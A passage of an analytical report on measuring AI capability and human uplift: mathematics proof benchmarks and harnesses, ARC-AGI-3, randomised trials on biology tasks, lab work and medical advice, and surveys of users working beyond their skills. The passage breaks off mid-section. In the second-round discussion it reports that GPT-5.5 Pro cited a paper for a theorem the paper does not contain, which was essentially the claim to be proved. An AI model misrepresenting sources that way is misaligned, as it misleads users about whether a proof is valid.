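For the second round, the organisers ran everything themselves. Each system got the ten problems as text and had 24 hours to answer, with no further contact. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written which. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counted a submission as a pass if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission, but no system passed on more than six.

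The screening made the problems harder than a random sample. In April the contributors had tried them on several leading models, and none had solved any of the final ten. The screening left out GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model, because the organisers couldn't use it without the company keeping the data.

The contributors had also written down in advance how long each problem had taken them. These times were a poor guide to what the systems could do. A topology problem had taken three or four hours, and all four systems solved it. A problem about lattices came out of four or five months of serious work by two mathematicians, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11, though part of those months went into discovering what to prove, which the model didn't have to do. Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT, had needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for a geometry problem. The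 four systems spent about $1,250 on it and made no substantial progress. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer cited one of Guth's papers for a theorem that the paper doesn't contain and that was essentially the statement to be proved.

We therefore can't assume that a model will fail on a problem that would take an expert months, or that it will succeed on one that an expert solved in a few days. Neither can users deciding which problems to give a model.

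Even when a problem's solution is unpublished, a model's solution may not be original. Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted one problem from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands whose proof he had already published. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof, in places line by line and with the same diagram labels. However, a harness called ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes differently from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger result along the way. The three mathematicians who set that problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it.

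### The third round

In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. The systems again had 24 hours and no human input, but this time they lost points for wrong answers, so a system could do better by leaving a question blank.

According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil passed nine problems and GPT-6 Astra, used without a harness from outside OpenAI, passed seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's harness Siege and an independent harness, MerLean, passed three or four each. The fifth system, Humanize, passed none. It used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

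Siege left five questions blank, so it was right on most of those it answered. For a user who can't check the answers, a system like this might be more useful than one with a higher score and more confident mistakes.

The rounds are too different to add together or read as a trend, because the problems, the permitted length of the proofs, the screening and the scoring all changed. GPT-5.5 Pro passed five of ten problems in June and GPT-6 Astra passed seven of a different ten in October, but the choice of problems could easily account for a difference of two. The October results alone show that current systems can solve most problems of this kind without human help, and each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

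### How much the harness adds

Three of the four systems in the second round used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, so the differences between those three come largely from the software around the model.

| Second-round system | Main model | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
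| GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the lattice problem because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. The single prompt solved that problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. In its announcement of the third round, First Proof puts ProofCouncil's improvement at two problems, which is right only if ProofCouncil gets credit for the missing answer. *ProofCouncil* (2026) notes that on the nine problems both attempted, ProofCouncil solved six and the single prompt solved four.

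The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the single prompt and passed the same five problems. Momus had software faults, so its one pass isn't a fair measure of either its design or the Gemini model. In the third round, MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model but passed fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. A harness can therefore improve results a good deal, make no difference, or make them worse.

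In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 against $36, or about $926 for each additional problem. It also called models from Anthropic and Google, so some of the gain may come from them rather than from how it organised the work.

A fair test of a harness would give the plain model the same budget. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 in the second round, enough to run the single prompt 27 times on every problem. Some of those runs might well have solved the two problems the single prompt missed. But someone would have had to find the correct proofs among 270 answers, which is much of what a good harness does.

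First Proof's referees graded only each system's final submission. When harness builders grade their own systems, the gains look larger. Jiang and colleagues report that their harness, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second round, while a plain model passed four. But language models did the grading, and one of the ten passes was for a partial result.

A harness has its largest effects outside mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).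 Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it scored 100% with an adapted one.

The two setups differ mainly in memory. A game takes many moves, and the software calls the model again for each decision. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between calls and compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that the same two changes tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the changes, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

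*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right to credit the software. The adapted harness contributes no ideas about the puzzles. It gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, and we wouldn't say that a person's notebook solved a puzzle because the person did worse without it. It would be as reasonable to say that the standard harness lowered the model's score. The adapted setup also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, because the model didn't have to keep redoing its reasoning.

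ProofCouncil differs in that it does considerably more than provide memory. On one probability problem, it had the models process about 700 times as much text as the single prompt did, and it solved the problem where the single prompt had failed. Here the software supplies persistence and review that the model doesn't provide by itself.

Some tests have found no effect. The harness for *FrontierMath Erdős* lets a model delegate work to copies of itself and search the offline papers, but neither feature made any difference compared with a very basic harness on an earlier set of open conjectures about number sequences. No harness has yet made up for a weak model. Humanize cost about $2,000 in October, and every answer it submitted had major errors.

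On the third round's figures, the harness accounts for at most two of ProofCouncil's nine solutions, while on ARC-AGI-3 it accounts for 30 to 37 percentage points. Neither the users nor, in most cases, the model's makers built these harnesses. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), eight people, most of them academics, developed the version of ProofCouncil that took part, including Liam Price.

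Price had learned by trial and error to check a model's answers in fresh chats and send it back for another try. Software like ProofCouncil does this kind of work without him. Its code is public, so a skill that a few unusually patient users had in the winter of 2025 is now largely available to anyone who can pay to run it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a test should evaluate the whole workflow, including the exact versions of the model and tools and any human intervention. That is sensible for predicting a result, but changing one part at a time is still useful for learning which part somebody would have to replace.

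### What people still did

No one helped the models during these tests, but people had selected and prepared the problems beforehand. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems and reviewed the new Lean statements. The First Proof contributors found questions that were worth asking, clear enough to state in a page and solvable in a few more pages. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI can come up with interesting conjectures or definitions.

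The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. Four of the ten problems in the second round stated the result and asked for a proof, which told the systems that it was true. Others asked a question without stating the answer, and on two of those Momus tried to prove the wrong answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* lets a model either prove or disprove each conjecture, so the wording gives no such hint, which may be one reason its scores are so much lower. For the unit distance conjecture, deciding to look for a counterexample was a large part of the difficulty.

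All of these tests also require a way to check whether an answer is right. In mathematics, a Lean program or a few referees can usually do this within days. A business plan or a diagnosis may take months to check, and even then the outcome may have other causes. A score of 9 out of 10 on First Proof is therefore no evidence that the same system would do as well on such problems, because a harness could not reliably select the best of its own drafts.

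## Randomised trials comparing people with AI, people without it, and AI alone

A person using a model might do better than the model alone, by catching its mistakes, or worse, by leaving out part of the question or ignoring a correct answer. To find out which, researchers need to test both on the same tasks.

### The three-arm design

The best design for this question has three arms: people working unaided, people working with AI, and AI working alone. Researchers assign people to the first two arms at random, so any difference in skill between those groups is due to chance.

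Comparing people with AI to people without it measures the uplift. Comparing people with AI to AI alone shows whether the person adds to the model's ability or loses some of it. A large uplift can occur alongside a large loss. If unaided people solve 20% of the tasks, people with AI 50% and AI alone 80%, the AI has more than doubled the share of tasks its users can solve, but they still solve 30 percentage points fewer than the AI does alone.

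| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| People with AI do better than both unaided people and AI alone | The person and the model each contribute something the other lacks |
| People with AI do as well as AI alone, and both do better than unaided people | Users mostly pass on the model's answers |
| AI alone does best, then people with AI, then unaided people | Users gain, but they lose part of the model's ability |
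| AI alone does best, and people with AI do no better than unaided people | The model has the ability, but it doesn't reach the users |
| People with AI do worse than unaided people | The AI misleads its users or distracts them from better methods |

A person using a model can score lower than the model would alone. Suppose the model is right on a share m of the tasks and shows the user the same answers it would have given alone. If the user keeps a right answer with probability k and replaces a wrong answer with a right one with probability f, the user's score is mk + (1 − m)f.

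Suppose a user keeps 90% of a model's right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. With a model that is right half the time, she scores 45% + 10% = 55%, five points better than the model alone. With a model that is right 90% of the time, she scores 81% + 2% = 83%, seven points worse than the model alone, because she has more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to fix. As models improve, we should expect people to score below AI alone more often, unless they also change how they use it.

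The AI-alone arm can overstate the model's performance, because the model often gets the task in a tidier form than a user would type. If a trial offers several models, comparing users with the best one is also somewhat unfair to the users, since they didn't know which model would do best. Measuring what people can do afterwards without the AI requires a different kind of trial.

### Novices on computer-based biology tests

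*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared all three conditions on eight sets of biology problems that people can do at a computer. Ten novices from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 novices, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, for up to 13 hours.

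The researchers randomly assigned the 47 to work with or without AI. The ten alternated between the two conditions, so most of the scores below don't come from a randomised trial in the strict sense. Alternating has the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. But ten people is a very small sample, and some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than average users.

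Everyone had access to the internet. The people with AI could also use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers. Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because it compares odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one).

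On the Virology Capabilities Test, where a perfect score is 1, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with AI also outscored experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, by 0.413 to 0.310, and novices without AI scored 0.104. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, experts scored 0.325 and novices with AI scored 0.253. The comparison with experts is less exact than the one between the two novice groups, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

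The uplift was large, but when Zhang and colleagues gave the questions directly to the models, the best model usually scored higher than the novices using models.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model), 0.107 (average model) |

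On LAB-Bench, novices with AI scored far below the best model alone. If they had always received that model's answer and never corrected a wrong one, they must have rejected 30% of its correct answers. If they had corrected one wrong answer in ten, that figure would be 37%. Some of the gap probably comes from novices using weaker models, though that can't explain all of it unless those models were much worse.

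Refusals don't seem to explain it either, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. More likely, they second-guessed the models too much. Most of them (83.1%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is normally a good habit, but a novice who can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes reject the right one. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time.

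Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, is the exception. Novices with AI beat even the best model there, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on less structured questions. That may be true, but the novices may also have done better because they could search the web, while the models alone answered from a single prompt. The exam's questions are public, and a few participants found them posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. The result is therefore weak evidence that the people added anything of their own.

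AI gave novices no uplift on one of the longer tasks, where they scored 0.582 without it and 0.534 with it. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the problem, and they think this meant participants had to read the right source but no longer had to find it. If so, part of the uplift on the other tests came from finding the right information quickly. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so this result is less reliable than the rest.

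### The same generation of models at the laboratory bench

A few months later, many of the same models made much less difference to people doing physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a laboratory without a teacher for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. 77 had language models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

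Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their primary outcome, the result that would count most. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is little evidence that AI helps in the laboratory or that it doesn't. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people with AI and 18.8% of those without it would succeed, and a group of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

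AI appears more helpful on the less demanding measures. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of people with AI completed the step.

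Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a large one looks unlikely.

People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the idea that using AI more helps more, because the estimate is imprecise and participants chose how much to use the models. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

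### Why written tests and physical work disagree

With roughly the same models, accuracy on the computer-based questions rose by a factor of about 3.5, but success in the laboratory probably rose by a factor of only 1.4. The participants also differed, but there are several reasons to expect the type of work to matter.

One explanation is that a test question already defines the problem. Experts wrote the biology questions in technical language and specified what information they wanted. The novices in the laboratory got only a general goal, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Someone who doesn't know what has gone wrong can't easily ask about it, and may not notice when the answer is incomplete.

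Much of the skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. The models could analyse photographs, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one, so their exchanges with the models were entirely in text.

Physical work also requires many steps to go right in a row. If a task has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 75% of the time, she completes only about 6% of her attempts. Advice that raised her success rate on one step to 95% would raise her completion rate to only about 7%. Participants could try again as often as they liked, but each attempt could take several days of the trial. AI could therefore help with many steps, as it seems to have done, without changing how many people finish.

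Some of the failures came from the models, which frequently gave wrong recommendations in the task that required choosing specific genetic material and reagents. Better models would have avoided these mistakes, which a more skilled user might also have caught. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right ones about equally often.

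The laboratory trial had no AI-alone arm because a language model can't do physical lab work. The closest substitute would be an experienced technician who follows the model's instructions exactly and adds nothing of her own. If she succeeded where the novices failed, the novices would have lacked manual skill or asked the model poor questions. If she failed too, the problem would be the instructions. Without such a test, we can't say how much of the model's ability the novices failed to use.

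### Where medical advice gets lost

The most detailed evidence that capability is lost between model and user comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose a response on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

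Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used web searches and their own knowledge.

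The models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants did so less than 34.5% of the time, whichever of the three models they used. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI, which implies a rate of 48% or less. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

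In this three-arm trial, the models could supply most of the medical knowledge the task required, but people who used them did slightly worse than people who didn't.

The researchers kept the conversations, so it is possible to see where the relevant conditions disappeared.

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model gets the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant | About 69% (average of the three models) |
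| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the loss occurred before the model had named anything relevant. To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

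Some of the errors came from the model rather than the users. Two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Choosing at random from the model's suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Some of the loss came from shortening the list, because listing fewer conditions gives fewer chances to include a relevant one. But the small difference in accuracy also shows that participants could hardly tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones.

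The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model, which played the patient and chatted with the medical model before answering. This is the substitution test of keeping the model and changing the user. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 points better than real people. This was still 34 points below the models given the whole scenario, so splitting the task into a conversation lowers accuracy a lot even when no human takes part. The simulated patients weren't good stand-ins for people, though, because how well they did on a scenario didn't predict how well people did on it.

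The 94.9% figure overstates what these models could do for a patient, because doctors had already decided which details belonged in the scenario. This is the main argument of *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper that uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and an organised case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an older study that the paper cites, a doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's story matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

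This helps explain why Liam Price could get so much from a model when these participants got so little. An Erdős problem is already formulated, so Price could give the model all of problem 1196 in one message without knowing which parts mattered. He could then pass the whole answer to someone who could understand it. A person with a headache has to decide what to mention and what to do with the reply.

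### Users with medical training

Some evidence supports the idea that the participants failed only because they knew too little medicine. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students, typically in their eighth semester, diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were.

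These students had enough training to understand a model's suggestions but not enough to solve most of the cases by themselves, so using a model could improve their results a lot.

Users with more training don't necessarily get better results. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and both groups did worse than AI alone. They also cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and the model alone did best. Experts have more reason to trust their own judgement, so they may reject more of a model's right answers. In the formula above, their f is probably higher than a novice's, but their k may be lower.

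### What newer models might change

The researchers collected the Oxford trial's data between August and October 2024, though *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. The three models it tested are now far behind the leading ones. Bean and colleagues say that newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but that nobody knows whether people using them would also do better.

Later studies haven't settled this. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on the Oxford trial for its evidence about how patients use models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated a different study of health advice, using 17 scenarios and newer models, including GPT-5.2. It found that the format of the question affects how often models seem to fail. But it had no human users, so it can't show whether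 people now describe their symptoms better or make better use of the answers.

A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions, and the second by giving fewer wrong suggestions. Or it could raise only the AI-alone score, from 95% to 99%. A repeat of the Oxford trial with a 2026 model would show which of these has happened, but nobody seems to have published one.

### AI against doctors who don't have it

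Some of the most impressive medical results come from studies that don't include a group of people using AI. Microsoft AI announced one such study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). It tested MAI-DxO, a harness that organises language models into a diagnostic system, against physicians.

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case and supplies each result on request, making up a realistic one if the case doesn't include it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the true one.

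EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and on 22% without them. The 36% is the fairer measure of physicians working without AI. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

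The harness accounts for part of these very large gaps. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), found that MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points.

The test also measures more than the AI-alone arm of the Oxford trial, because the system has to decide what to ask. But its questions are answered by a model with the complete case file, whereas real patients can forget things, misunderstand questions and mention the important symptom last.

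Because no physician used MAI-DxO, the results don't show how much it would help one. A system that is right in 83% of cases could raise physicians' accuracy from 36% to 80%, or only to 45% if they overruled it whenever it disagreed with them. The study also compared the system only with individual physicians, although a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such cases. It didn't measure whether any patient got better.

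### Would training or a better interface close the gap?

People often respond to these trials by saying that the users just weren't very good at using AI. If so, training or better software should remove most of the loss.

There is little evidence that training helps people use AI better. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, including practice in writing prompts and dealing with false answers, before the researchers split them into groups. The group with AI still gained little from it. But because both groups had the training, the trial doesn't show what effect the training had, and four hours isn't much for a skill that Price and Barreto spent months learning. The trial also found no clear sign that people with more experience of language models benefited more, although it was too small to rule this out.

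On most of the computer-based biology tests, the most helpful lesson would have been to paste the question into the best model and copy out the answer. On LAB-Bench, that would have raised the average novice's score from 0.422 to 0.605. But it would close the gap by removing the user's judgement from the process, which makes it a strange skill to teach.

The same advice would go badly wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, where the best model was wrong about 79% of the time. A useful course would therefore have to teach people when to defer to the model, but a novice usually cannot tell how reliable a model is on a given question.

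The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much better interfaces could help. Suppose new software got every important detail from the user, so that the model named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. If users still kept about half of those suggestions, they would score about 48%, roughly what the control group managed without AI. If the software instead only made sure that users kept every relevant condition the model mentioned, they would score about 69%. Collecting better information would by itself bring less than half as much benefit as making sure users keep the model's relevant suggestions, even though it is the more obvious improvement.

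Conveying the right answer to users is difficult because software can't highlight the right suggestion unless the model can identify it. The software could present fewer options and firmly recommend one, which would help when the model is right but do more harm when it is wrong.

For physical work, Hong and colleagues suggest software that guides people's questions, or augmented reality, which displays instructions over what the user is looking at. This seems promising given how much the participants relied on videos, but the trial didn't test it.

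Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. This would show whether the system can get the information it needs from real patients. It would take another trial to show whether patients understand its answers and act on them.

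## People doing work outside their own skills, and what they can do afterwards without AI

In everyday use, people choose their own tasks rather than doing ones set by researchers in a trial, and many say that AI lets them do work they couldn't do before. Company records and surveys give some idea of how common this is. But finding out whether the users have become more capable themselves requires testing them again without AI.

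### How often people do things they couldn't do alone

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) has the largest set of records. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, in one week of November 2025, and had Claude judge from each transcript whether the user could have completed the task without it. Anthropic reports that Claude judged the user able to do so in 88% of conversations and unable in the other 12%. The share of requests beyond the user was 18% for software development and 4% for help with everyday life.

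In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and held 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Anthropic reports that 27% of the work the engineers did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that 75% of users in a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies said they could complete tasks they previously couldn't. Its examples are data analysis and coding.

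The 75% is a share of people and the 12% is a share of conversations, so both could be true. If every conversation had a 12% chance of being about something the user couldn't do alone, about 75% of users would have had at least one such conversation after 11 conversations (1 − 0.88¹¹). Someone who had used ChatGPT for something new only once, such as writing a small program, could truthfully have said yes to OpenAI.

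Anthropic's 27% measures how much extra work Claude made possible, whether or not people had the skills to do it themselves. It includes scaling up projects, building useful but nonessential tools such as interactive dashboards, and exploring ideas that would not have been worth exploring by hand. An engineer who could have built a dashboard in two days, but never would have, has saved time without gaining a new ability. The figure is also rough, because people in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from five bands, the lowest being 0–20%. If the researchers averaged the midpoints, they would have got 10% even if Claude had made no extra work possible.

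### What a transcript or a survey can show

When Claude rates a user's expertise from a transcript, it doesn't rely on the user's memory or pride, but it sees only what the user typed. It can mistake an expert writing in a hurry for a beginner, or a beginner who pastes in an expert's question for an expert. Price's prompt about problem 1196, for example, could easily have come from a number theorist.

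Anthropic compared its ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and considers its ratings accurate in direction but not exact. The comparison is a reasonable check for questions such as what the task was. It is much less reassuring about what the user could have done alone, because the human researcher doesn't know that either. Asking some of the users to do the task without Claude would be a way to find out.

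Small rating errors could make a big difference to the 12% figure. Suppose only 5% of conversations were really beyond the user. If Claude recognised 80% of these but also wrongly put 8% of the other conversations in the same group, it would report 11.6% (4% + 7.6%), more than twice the true share.

Claude judged 67% of all the conversations successful. If the same rate held for tasks beyond the user, about 8% of conversations would have given the user something they couldn't have produced. The true share may well be lower, since success was less common for software (61%) than for everyday life (78%).

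*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people in a February 2026 sample were slightly less able to do their tasks without AI than those in an earlier sample, even though the prompts were simpler and the tasks slightly shorter. Many casual users had joined in the meantime, so the change may have come from users knowing less rather than from tasks becoming harder.

The OpenAI survey is decent evidence that people are attempting new kinds of work, because workers usually know whether they have written a program before. The company's usage data support this, showing a 36% increase in coding-related messages from workers outside technical departments. But the survey is weak evidence that the programs were any good, because someone who has never programmed is badly placed to judge them. It also doesn't show whether these workers could have learned to do the work themselves in a week. Axios'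 *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, and OpenAI has the same interest.

### More recent figures

In a survey by Anthropic (2026), 82% of about 9,700 Claude users said AI had increased the scope of their work. "Scope" could mean harder work, more varied work or just more of it.

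A Microsoft survey of 331 developers, published in October 2026, separates these a little better. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Lets Developers Do Work They Can't Check* (2026), an AI-generated article, 36.9% of the answers described work that AI put within reach, and 24.2% described work beyond the developer's own skill. These are shares of answers, not of developers or their working time. One developer mentioned taking on problems that "would have been out of reach solo", which sounds more like a lack of people than a lack of skill.

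Anthropic also published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that month. The study followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Employees also seem to be changing the kind of work they do. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that those with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. When AI took over writing short texts for the company's website, the team that had written them moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

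This doesn't show that the employees needed AI to make these moves. A company growing as fast as Anthropic has plenty of openings, and people learned new jobs before AI.

### What the user still has to know

Programming is the best-documented case of people working outside their skills. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs.

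Claude inferred each user's occupation where it could, and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required hard evidence, such as a program passing its tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Counting partial successes, the figures were 89% and 88%.

People who don't program for a living did nearly as well as people who do. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

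"Novice" here refers to a user's expertise at the task, not their job title. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can state exactly which rules a program must apply when it reconciles the accounts, and who notices when it gets an unusual case wrong at the end of the month. She counts as an expert at this task, even though writing Python is outside her skills. In the typical session, users likewise made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

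These results are somewhat circular because Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. If a session went well for some other reason, the user may have looked more expert than they were. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and similar value, which helps control for differences between tasks but doesn't address the circularity.

Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, measured experience separately from the sessions. They followed 36 students through a graduate course on data science for product managers in spring 2025. Some had studied computer science and others came from business. They all had the same AI assistant, a version of Google's Gemini built into their programming software.

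In a first exercise, students had about 15 minutes for each task, and this time limit may have removed the advantage of technical experience. They had much more time for the homework that followed, and those with more technical experience did better. Neither familiarity with language models nor communication skills predicted success, though students rated themselves on both.

Records of the students' activity suggest a reason. Experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used the assistant to improve their plans, for example by asking for better charts. Novices mostly used it to fix immediate problems, such as error messages. Fifteen minutes is probably too short to do much more than get something working, so the experienced students can't use their advantage.

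Ma and colleagues had checked beforehand that the assistant couldn't complete the assignments from simple instructions alone, which guaranteed that students would have something to contribute. The assistant was probably one of Google's lightweight models, so a current assistant might leave students much less to do.

In a data-science course, data science is both the subject and the method, so a student's technical experience is knowledge of the subject, like the accountant's knowledge of accounting. This may be why the study seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that a programming background hardly matters.

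### Three experiments that take the AI away

In the studies described so far, participants kept their access to AI. A *removal test* compares people who have worked with AI to people who haven't, when neither group can use it.

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (2024), Wiles and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual work, such as writing a program to clean and combine two datasets. Only some of the consultants could use ChatGPT. The firm's data scientists did the same tasks as a benchmark. Afterwards, the consultants took a knowledge test without AI.

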